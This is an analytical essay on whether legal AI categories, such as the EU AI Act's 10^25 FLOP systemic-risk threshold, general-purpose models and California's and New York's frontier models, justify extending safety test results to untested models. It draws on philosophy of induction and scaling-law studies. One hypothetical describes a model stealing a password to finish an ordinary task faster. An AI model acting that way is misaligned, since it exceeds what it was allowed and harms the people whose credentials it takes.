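# Whether compute thresholds and the general-purpose AI category support generalisations about safety

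## How the law defines the categories and what a safety generalisation claims

Several laws sort AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, or by how many different tasks they can do. The European Union's AI Act does both. California and New York combine computation with the developer's revenue. Developers of models in these categories have extra duties, such as testing the models for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. Legislators drew the categories to settle who owes which duty, but people also talk about what "frontier models" or "general-purpose models" can do as if a finding about some of them held for the rest.

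Suppose evaluators have tested whether ten models, each trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and all ten failed. An eleventh model, also above 10^25, has not been tested. How far should the ten failures lower the estimated chance that the eleventh can do it? The eleventh may have used thirty times as much computation as any of the others and come from a company that has never published a safety test. It may have nothing in common with the ten except being above the threshold. The same problem arises if all ten succeeded and a regulator wants to treat the eleventh as dangerous before anyone has tested it.

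A *safety generalisation* is a claim that a safety-relevant property found in some members of a category holds, or probably holds, in its other members. Extending the ten results to other members of a category is a claim of this kind. Its strength depends partly on what the category's definition guarantees that members share. For the legal categories, the legal texts show what members must share.

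### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of systems and applications by other developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce this definition. It applies however the provider releases the model, but excludes models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. It includes models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its own data without human labels, but does not require this kind of training. The definition sets no numerical threshold and does not mention risk.

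The AI Act introduces a size threshold for general-purpose models in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide its interpretation. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarises the relevant ones. Under recital 97, the definition should rest on "key functional characteristics", above all generality and the ability to do many distinct tasks competently. Recital 98 uses size as a proxy for these capabilities, so that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained by self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, because they produce text, audio, images or video flexibly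 enough to suit many tasks.

The European Commission's guidelines move further away from function. The Commission decided that listing the capabilities and tasks that make a model general was not feasible, and that providers needed something simple to check. Its indicative criterion is that the model's training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) exceeds 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and that the model can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Language qualifies because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators have a narrower range, but the Commission thought their output flexible enough to include them.

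The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly what developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data, so it translates recital 98 into compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with the consultation draft, records that the draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission explained the change in a footnote to the guidelines. Several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission judged them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It raised the threshold because of whom it wanted to regulate, not because anyone had found that models between 10^22 and 10^23 behaved differently from those above. The category was already large at 10^23. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, written just before the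 obligations began in August 2025, cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 possibly above it.

A model that meets the criterion but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not a general-purpose model, and one that doesn't meet it may still be general-purpose. In the guidelines' examples, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both parts of the criterion, since it generates text and has ten times the required compute, but it is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. A chess model trained with the same compute fails the output test and is also too narrow. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on broad text from the internet is general-purpose. These are the Commission's interpretations and are not binding; only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

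Being general-purpose in the sense of Article 3(63) guarantees only that a model can do many different things competently. If the eleventh model meets that definition, it may or may not be able to break into networks.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 line

General-purpose models with systemic risk form a smaller category above the general-purpose one. Article 51, as given by the online edition ai-act-law.eu, sets out two ways a model can qualify for it.

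One route is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Evaluators are supposed to establish this with suitable tools, including benchmarks. Article 51(2) also allows training compute as a proxy. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can rebut this.

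The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and other evaluations of capability, the model's reach in the EU market (which is presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users), and the number of registered end-users. Reach and user numbers describe a model's customers, so two models with identical weights could score very differently on them.

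The presumption contains a small safety generalisation with two steps. The first is that a large amount of compute implies capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. This is an empirical claim and could be false of a given model. The second is that such capabilities imply systemic risk. This follows largely from the legal definition, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale down the value chain. The European Commission says that models above the threshold "typically" present systemic risks and accepts that there can be exceptions.

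The Commission treats "most advanced" as relative and expects the level of capability it describes to rise over time, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until someone amends it. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 can be far behind it in 2026 and still be above the threshold, along with every larger model since. Because the category has no upper limit, it includes both a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with a hundred times as much. "All models tested above 10^25 lacked this ability" is therefore a different claim in different years.

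Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act (secondary legislation under powers in the Act itself) when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. It had probably not done so by late November 2026. In late April the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave both 10^23 and 10^25. Earlier that month Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it mainly postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements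 unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, also lists new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, and notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives 18 July 2026, which would mean a new edition, but because the day and month match, the note most likely has the year wrong.

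### How to count the operations

For large language models of the standard design (dense transformers, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token), the guidelines give an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

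Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Meta's technical report gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Digital Magazin's *Neu*, an article in the German trade press, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Llama's training compute at about the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold. The guidelines tolerate an error of 30% in a provider's estimate, and Llama would exceed the threshold even if its true figure were 30% lower. The tolerance matters for models closer to the threshold, because a provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith may have a model whose real total is almost 1.2 × 10^25.

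If a model's architecture makes its operations hard to count, a provider can estimate compute from hardware use instead, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak operations per second and the share of that peak actually reached (utilisation). One of the guidelines' unnamed examples took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

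Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, very different models can have similar totals. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the general-purpose threshold, while a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above it. The billion-parameter indicator in recital 98 would instead point to the larger model as the general-purpose one. Both measures are proxies for generality and neither ordering is a mistake, but they rank these real models differently.

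The total also depends on accounting rules. For the 10^23 criterion, a provider counts the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, including what it used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples it discarded. The provider excludes compute spent on evaluations and, in distillation, where a model is trained to imitate another, usually larger "parent" model, the compute that trained the parent. A distilled model may therefore have learned a good deal from a parent far above the threshold while its own count stays low.

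The compute categories are therefore *procedurally defined*, meaning that a model's membership depends on a rule about how developers made it or how someone measured it, not on a shared safety property.

### The American definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The definition also requires generality, since a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The statute places its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, on "large frontier developers",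 whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure and, since its amendment in 2026, the same $500 million revenue condition. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had a $100 million threshold for compute spending instead of the revenue condition.

Both states took the number from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequence data. The biological threshold depended partly on what a model learned from, which is much more closely tied to a particular hazard than the number of operations alone.

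Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and well below the American one. A claim that ten models "above the threshold" passed a test is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which threshold. The revenue condition concerns the developer, not the model. If a start-up and a high-revenue company each trained the same model, both copies would show the same abilities in tests, but only the high-revenue company would owe the full set of duties.

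### Three inferences that go by one name

People who say that a test result "generalises" may have any of three inferences in mind.

One of the ten models, trained by a hypothetical company called Alder, broke into none of the forty simulated networks on which evaluators tested it. Concluding that it would also fail against a forty-first, or against a real network with a skilled person coaching it, requires an inference from tested to untested tasks *within one model*. Much of the science of evaluation is about this kind of inference, which has nothing to do with categories of models. But if the result does not hold for Alder's model beyond those forty networks, it gives little basis for conclusions about other companies' models.

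Suppose the eleventh model is Alder's model with some extra training in customer service. There is then a strong and specific reason to expect a similar result, because the two models share most of their weights, all of their original data and a developer. This is an inference *from one model to another*, and it would be just as strong without any mention of the 10^25 threshold.

Finally, suppose all we know about the eleventh model is that it is above 10^25. The inference then relies only on membership and runs *from a category to a new member*. One way to state the inference is to compare two probabilities: the chance that the eleventh model has the ability given only that it is above 10^25, and the same chance given also that ten others above 10^25 lacked it. If the first is 40% and the second 10%, the ten results were informative about the eleventh model. If both are 40%, they were informative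 only about the ten models tested. Even a real drop may be too small to act on. A fall from 40% to 35% is evidence, but it would not justify waiving a test.

The inferences relevant to compute thresholds and the general-purpose category are those between models, whether they start from a single related model or from the whole category. In practice, the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Someone who bases the claim "models of this class can't do that" on ten models and applies it to an eleventh may be relying, without saying so, on the fact that three of the ten came from the same company as the eleventh.

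The law blurs them too, by the way it counts models. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle of one model. A provider could retrain how its model responds to requests for hacking help a year after release, and in law it would still be the same model. As a matter of evidence, the tests from before the retraining describe a different object, and applying them to the new version is an inference from one model to another. (Where a different company makes the changes, the guidelines ask whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.)

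### Four kinds of property that might carry over

"All ten failed to break in" also has several possible explanations. The models may have been unable to do it, or able but declined. A filter may have caught the attempt before any command reached the network, or the developer may never have given the model the tools to make one. These explanations can look identical on an evaluator's results sheet, and there is no reason to expect them to carry over equally well to the eleventh model.

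A model's inability to do something is a fact about its *capability*, meaning what it can do when testers elicit it well by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Compute thresholds are most likely to support generalisations about capability, because legislators meant compute to stand for it. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and don't claim that it is a proxy for anything else.

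Whether a model declines depends on its *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when nothing forces the choice. Two models might both be able to break into the network, but when given an ordinary task that would go faster with a stolen password, one steals the password and the other reports that it is stuck. A developer can produce that difference by training two copies of the same base model on different examples of good conduct, using so little additional compute that both stay in the same legal categories. Article 3(63), Article 51(2) and the American statutes do not refer to such tendencies.

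The filter is a *safeguard*, a measure that a developer adds to a model or its deployment to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Safeguards can change overnight without any change to the model. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class. This is sensible as regulation, because otherwise a provider could escape the duty to maintain safeguards by pointing to the ones it has. But it means the class can contain both a closely monitored commercial service and a set of weights that anyone may download and run without a filter, so finding good filters on ten members is not enough to conclude that an eleventh has them.

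Withholding the tools belongs with the *developer's practices*, which cover how it tests, whom it gives access, how well it protects the weights from theft and whether it reports incidents. These practices attach to a company, so they might well recur across its models but not across a competitor's. Unlike generalisations about the other properties, a generalisation about practices could rest on the law. The European Commission lists model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the duties of every provider of a model with systemic risk. If ten such providers run adversarial tests, there is decent reason to expect an eleventh to do so because the law requires it and the Commission can impose fines, and observing the first ten adds little to that expectation.

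## When a category supports induction

When ten models in a category have been tested, expectations about what an eleventh can do, or tends to do, have to come mostly from those ten. Their results might be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what puts the models in one group. Philosophers have worked on this question for seventy years, mainly using gemstones and animals as examples.

### Copper, third sons and grue

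Nelson Goodman gave the problem its modern form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect that other pieces do too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the other men in the room are. Both inferences move from an F that is G towards "all Fs are G", so their logical form can't explain why only the first is good.

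Goodman then made the problem worse by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. A grue thing doesn't have to change colour. Every emerald examined so far is green, and since t has not arrived, every one is also grue. Each is therefore evidence for both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses conflict about any emerald first examined after t, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

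Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a colour word needs a date depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" the other way round from grue, so that a bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define green, because a green thing is grue if someone examines it before t and bleen otherwise.

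Goodman's own solution relies on how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. They have projected "green" many times, meaning that they found it true of some things and predicted it of others. Hardly anyone has projected "grue" outside philosophy. Goodman calls a predicate that has often been projected *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, his rule is to drop the one with the less entrenched predicates. The record belongs to the class of things rather than the word, so the French "vert" is as entrenched as "green".

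Goodman lets new predicates inherit standing from older ones. This matters for a category that a legislature has just coined, such as "trained with more than 10^25 operations", which has little standing of its own because nobody projected anything from it before the 2020s. His example is a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that each held marbles of a single colour, though the colour differed from bag to bag. If she then draws one red marble from a new bag, it is strong evidence that the rest of that bag is red. It would be weak evidence if the earlier bags had held mixed colours. Goodman calls the claim that every bag is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*. For AI models, the counterpart would be a record of how uniform earlier size classes, such as models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, were in the property at issue.

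A category can support induction about one property but not another. If bags of marbles are uniform in colour but may be mixed in size, drawing a large red marble is good evidence that the next one from that bag is red, but no evidence that it is large. A category is therefore *projectible* only relative to a property, when finding that property in some members is a reason to expect it in others. Copper is projectible for conductivity but not for shape, since one piece may be a coin and the next a pipe. The men in the room are a useless category for predicting birth order but a decent one for predicting who heard the fire alarm.

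Entrenchment describes which predicates people trust. It doesn't explain why trusting them works, and people have been projecting star signs for two thousand years.

### What might hold a category together

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) discusses grue together with a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to support the claim about ravens. Quine argues that "raven" and "black" are projectible but their complements are not. He makes an exception for complements within a narrower group, since "male human" and "non-male human" are both projectible. By the same reasoning, "models below 10^25" might also support inductions, as long as the category covers only AI models.

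Quine held that projectible predicates are those that pick out kinds, and that kinds rest on similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. He thought this settled little, because he could find no respectable general definition of similarity. People and animals have a rough innate sense of it, which natural selection has presumably fitted to regularities in nature. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes how this "animal sense of similarity" gives way to standards that depend on scientific hypotheses. For example, zoologists have good reasons to group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, even though it looks much like an ordinary mouse.

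Richard Boyd argued that a good scientific category depends on a mechanism, and many philosophers of biology adopted his view. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, quotes Boyd's definition of a kind as a cluster of properties that often occur together, plus the "homeostatic" mechanisms that bring this about. For a biological species, Boyd's list of mechanisms includes gene exchange inside certain populations and reproductive isolation from others, common selection pressures, and limits on how an organism can develop. Members can lack some of the properties in the cluster; a tiger with three legs is still a tiger, and a vet who has treated healthy tigers still knows a good deal about it.

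An example of Christopher Peacocke's, which Slater discusses, shows why someone might insist on a mechanism. A roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row, and an observer sees the first fifty spins. "All hundred spins land on red" is true, but if the observer knows that the wheel is unbiased, she has no reason to bet on red for the fifty-first. Peacocke concluded that a sound induction needs some condition that explains why all the Fs are G.

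Carl Craver found a difficulty in Boyd's account, which Slater also reports. We can say that two things belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism produced them only if we know when two mechanisms are of the same kind. That is the sort of question the account was supposed to answer. Scientists can often group mechanisms together or split them, depending on what they want to explain. AI training raises the same difficulty. Suppose two companies train models to predict text, and one of them then spends months rewarding its model for solving programming problems. Whether the companies used the same mechanism depends on whether we want to explain the models' vocabulary or their behaviour when a programming task is impossible.

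Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, appeals to history instead. Members of a *historical kind* are alike because they were copied from one another or from common ancestors, or because the same surroundings shaped them. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, says that copying or reproduction is also central to Millikan's theory of biological functions. In her *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences*, Millikan argues that the interesting higher kinds in biology are generally historical kinds. Some social kinds are too. Her *A Common Structure for Concepts of Individuals, Stuffs, and Basic Kinds* (1998) gives the example of doctors within one culture, who behave alike because older doctors trained them, they imitate role models and the same laws apply to them. Copying is imperfect, so generalisations about historical kinds have exceptions.

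Millikan argues that if a psychological term stands for whatever plays a certain role, then humans, apes, Martians and robots might all qualify with very different things going on inside, and no single science could cover them all. The AI Act also defines a general-purpose model by function. If two such models had arisen independently and worked on unrelated principles, Millikan's view would give little reason to expect further similarities between them. Actual models are much more closely related, because their developers copy architectures and training methods from one another and use much of the same text from the internet. This shared ancestry could support inductions even though the legal definition doesn't mention it.

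Khalidi describes scientists as revising a category until its members share projectible properties that help to explain other things. His own account, in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* (2013), is causal. It is enough that one or a few core properties cause many others, even if no mechanism actively keeps the cluster together. Lithium, for example, is defined by its three protons, whose charge determines how many electrons an atom holds and so how it reacts.

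Polymers, another of Khalidi's cases, are closer to the compute categories. A polymer is a long molecule built from repeated units, but no particular number of units makes a molecule a polymer. Chemists require only that it be long enough that adding or removing a few units makes no real difference. The category still supports many inductions, because long chains tangle, and tangled chains make liquids thick and solids stretchy. A category can therefore support induction even if it depends on size and has no natural boundary.

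### The argument from stipulation

Jade is the standard example of a category that fails. Jewellers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and crystal structure. Jadeite has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre and nephrite about 3.0. Someone who weighed ten lumps of jade and got 3.3 each time might predict 3.3 for the eleventh, and would be wrong if the ten were jadeite and the eleventh nephrite. Jaegwon Kim pressed this point in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). He asked whether we would still consider a law about jade well confirmed after learning that every sample behind it had been jadeite. (Jade does better with other properties. Both minerals are tough enough for fine carving, so a carver can generalise across them.)

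A sceptic might think that the legal categories for AI are in a worse position than jade, which covers only two minerals. The argument would go like this:

1. Legislators and regulators fix these AI categories by stipulation.
2. A category that someone fixes by stipulation tracks no mechanism.
3. Only categories that track a mechanism support induction.
4. So these AI categories do not support induction.

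The argument gets some of its appeal from a common picture of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes natural kinds as groupings that do not depend on humans, and reports that people take the existence of such kinds to justify scientific inference. On this picture, a compute threshold negotiated in Brussels is a weaker candidate for supporting inference, because people chose it.

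The compute thresholds, including 10^25, were certainly stipulated rather than discovered. The Commission moved its lower threshold to leave out research groups, which is not how Khalidi's scientists refine a kind. The general-purpose category is less clear-cut. Legislators chose generality as the criterion, but whether a given model is general is a question of fact, as with the Commission's example of a speech-transcription model.

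Thomasson (2003) argues that we have a form of privileged knowledge of our own institutional kinds, which protects us from some ignorance and error about them. The EU can't be mistaken about where its own threshold lies, but a safety generalisation is about what else the models above that threshold have in common, and the EU can be completely mistaken about that.

The claim that stipulated categories track no mechanism is much weaker. Buildings over 50 metres tall are an example. The cutoff is arbitrary, and 48 would have done just as well, but height itself has physical effects. Just raising water 50 metres takes about 4.9 bar of pressure, which many city mains can't supply. So if ten buildings over 50 metres have pumps, an eleventh very probably has them too. We can't infer from the same ten buildings what colour the eleventh's facade is or whether its tenants prop the fire doors open,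 because height has little to do with either. The fire doors may matter more to the tenants' safety than the pumps do.

John Stuart Mill observed that white things have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever is connected with it. Buildings over 50 metres are all tall, and they share a fair number of other properties connected with height. Models above 10^25 FLOP were all trained with a large amount of compute, and they share whatever other properties are connected with that.

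A category with a lower limit and no upper limit also supports generalisations about minimums better than generalisations about maximums. Any building over 50 metres has at least the water-pressure problem of a 50-metre building, but ten buildings between 50 and 80 metres that don't sway noticeably in the wind are poor evidence about a 400-metre tower. Similarly, if the ability to break into networks rises with compute, ten failed break-ins by models just above 10^25 FLOP are weak evidence that a model trained with thirty times as much compute would also fail. Ten successes would be a much better reason to worry about the larger model. The category may therefore be more useful for extending findings of danger than findings of safety, at least for abilities that grow with compute.

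A sceptic can rightly reply that height, not the category "over 50 metres", explains all these cases, and that anyone who knows a building's exact height can ignore the category. This is a good reason to ask for a model's actual training compute when someone has the figure. But the category still carries information, because someone who knows only that a building is over 50 metres knows something useful about its plumbing.

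Slater argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a category to support induction. It isn't sufficient because mechanisms fail. The thermostat in his guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but his guests will still have cold nights if the wiring is unreliable. His example of a useful category without a mechanism comes from fruit flies. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but do not interbreed. Slater thinks a biologist can reasonably treat their whole genus as a kind, although no exchange of genes keeps the two species alike. They inherited their traits from common ancestors, and little has disturbed those traits since.

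On Slater's account induction needs only a certain sort of stability, which he illustrates with a clique of friends. Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim go around together, so anyone who spots Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can expect Sarah and Tim to be there as well. They needn't stay long. A cluster of properties is "cliquishly stable" when many of its parts are reliable signs of the whole:

■(([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …)

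Here [φ] is the whole cluster, [φ₁] and [φ₂] are parts of it, and x is any individual thing. The arrow means "makes probable", and the black square means that the statement after it holds robustly. Slater takes his idea of robustness from Marc Lange's work on laws of nature, in which a stable set of truths would still have held if other things had gone differently. The stability required depends on the purpose. A species that natural selection is splitting can still be a good category for medicine, because the split takes far longer than any course of treatment. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero defends an even simpler view, that a kind is natural exactly to the degree that it is projectible.

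AI models could resemble the fruit flies. Two companies might produce similar models because both started from the same published recipe and neither has had a reason to depart from it. An evaluator could generalise from one model to the other for as long as both companies keep to the recipe.

Slater can say that fifty reds in a row on an unbiased roulette wheel are no basis for induction because the streak is fragile, since a slightly different push would have produced a black. But an observer knows this only because she knows how roulette wheels work. From the fifty results alone, the streak would look stable. Slater is probably right that a category can support induction without a common mechanism, but someone with ten results, all from the past two years, usually needs some idea of what produced them before she can tell a stable pattern from a streak. Without that, she needs a long record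 across many developers and conditions.

The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, because both of the general claims about mechanisms are too strong. A more modest conclusion does follow, namely that a legislature's decision to define a category is no reason to think the category projectible for any particular property. Anyone who extends a finding from tested members to untested ones has to explain what connects that property with compute or generality, or show that the pattern has held for a long time.

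### Four properties of models above 10^25 FLOP

The easiest inference is that a model above the threshold was expensive to train. At the chip speed and utilisation in the Commission's example, 10^25 operations would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or roughly $11 million at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour. This inference rests on arithmetic and the price of computing, and would be just as secure if nobody had looked at the ten earlier models. But it depends on the date. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, a model could pass the threshold for about $110,000, and its developer might be a university department.

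The ten models do provide evidence about whether an eleventh will have broad knowledge. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 FLOP. That much text is easiest to find in a very large and varied collection, and a model that learns to predict such text picks up many facts. This is the kind of causal connection Khalidi has in mind, though it also depends partly on developers wanting products for many uses. A developer could instead train repeatedly on the same data or spend the whole computation on weather forecasting, and a compute count would not distinguish the result from a chatbot. The EU's systemic-risk category, however, would exclude the weather model as too narrow. If ten models above the threshold all have broad knowledge, that is evidence that developers do in practice use large computations in ways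 that produce it, and so a reason to expect it in the eleventh. The inference again supports only a floor, because a lack of virology knowledge in the ten models would be no reason to expect the same lack in the eleventh.

Refusal of harmful requests has no such connection with compute. Suppose all ten models decline to help with a burglary. If a developer had skipped the small amount of training that teaches a model to refuse, its model would still be above 10^25 FLOP but would probably help, so the link between compute and refusal is fragile by Slater's test.

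The ten refusals may still deserve some weight, because a pattern that could easily have been different can still last. Slater's example is Cletus, a clumsy archer who won yesterday's tournament by luck. He could easily have lost, but it will always be true that he won. Refusals are less secure than a past event, since each new developer has to choose them again, but customers, lawyers and the example of competitors give developers lasting reasons to do so. Those reasons resemble the ones that make Millikan's doctors behave alike. They apply to companies that sell assistants to the public, whatever the size of the model, but may not apply to a laboratory that releases a model with only pre-training for others to build on. "Commercial assistant" is therefore a considerably better basis for the inference than "above 10^25", although it is hard to choose among the many groups to which a model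 belongs, a difficulty statisticians call the reference class problem. A law could also create the missing link between the threshold and refusals by requiring refusal training above it. The category would then change its own members, as Ian Hacking thought that classifying people often does.

The month of release is like being a third son in Goodman's example. Even if all ten models came out in March, we would have no reason to expect the eleventh to, unless something outside the models explained the pattern. A legal deadline at the start of April might explain it, because developers could have hurried to release before new duties applied. The deadline would then justify the prediction, but only for models whose developers faced the same deadline. The category does support a generalisation about the year of release, because training on this scale takes chips that did not exist in 2015, so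 a model above 10^25 FLOP is almost certainly recent.

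## What training compute predicts about a model

We could infer something about an eleventh building over 50 metres from the first ten because height affects water pressure in the same way in every building. For AI models, the closest equivalent is the regularities called *scaling laws*, which relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text.

### From operations to abilities

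During pre-training, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its prediction error, or loss, is high when it gave the real next token a low probability. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that this error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the relation in terms of parameters and data:

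L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann's team estimated the exponents on P and D at about 0.3, so multiplying P by ten roughly halves the second term, and multiplying D by ten roughly halves the third. Since C ≈ 6PD, doing both takes a hundred times as much compute.

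The link between lower error and broad ability is less exact. A model predicts the last line of a worked chemistry problem better if it can do the chemistry, and the training text also contains legal arguments, computer code and much else, so training that reduces overall error tends to improve many abilities together. Scores on any one test usually follow an S-shaped curve, in which small models do no better than chance, larger ones improve quickly and the largest level off near the maximum score. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the lower part of this curve on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little or no better than random guessing. Above it, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If skill at breaking into networks follows a similar curve,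 ten failures may show only that the ten models are still on its flat lower part.

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes as a developer scales up a single training recipe. The constants in the formula depend on the architecture, the data and the training method, so a company can use its small training runs to forecast the results of a large one that follows the same recipe. A regulator who knows only that two companies' models were each trained with more than 10^25 operations cannot compare them this way unless their recipes are similar.

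### How much of the difference between models compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the relation across developers. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated each model's compute as 6PD and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression has this form:

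log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Converting scores to log-odds turns the S-shaped curve into roughly a straight line. By this estimate, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 30% to about 49%, or from 90% to about 95%.

Compute therefore matters across developers, but it accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores. Adding the developer and release period raised the total to 53%. Using all three to predict a model's score would reduce the typical error by only about 31%, on the log-odds scale, compared with guessing the average every time.

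Some of the unexplained variation comes from how Mertens and colleagues built the sample. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of far fewer base models, and each version has the same compute figure as its base, so compute can't account for any difference between versions of the same base model. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained more of the variation, at 45%, and the full regression explained 64%.

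The spread was still wide among the major developers. After allowing for compute, developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. If one company released two models in the same period with the same training compute, and the one at the 10th percentile scored 35%, the one at the 90th would score about 65%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, models at the 90th percentile were 186 times as efficient. Breaking into networks is also a specialised skill that developers can train for directly, so compute may predict it less well than it predicts general knowledge.

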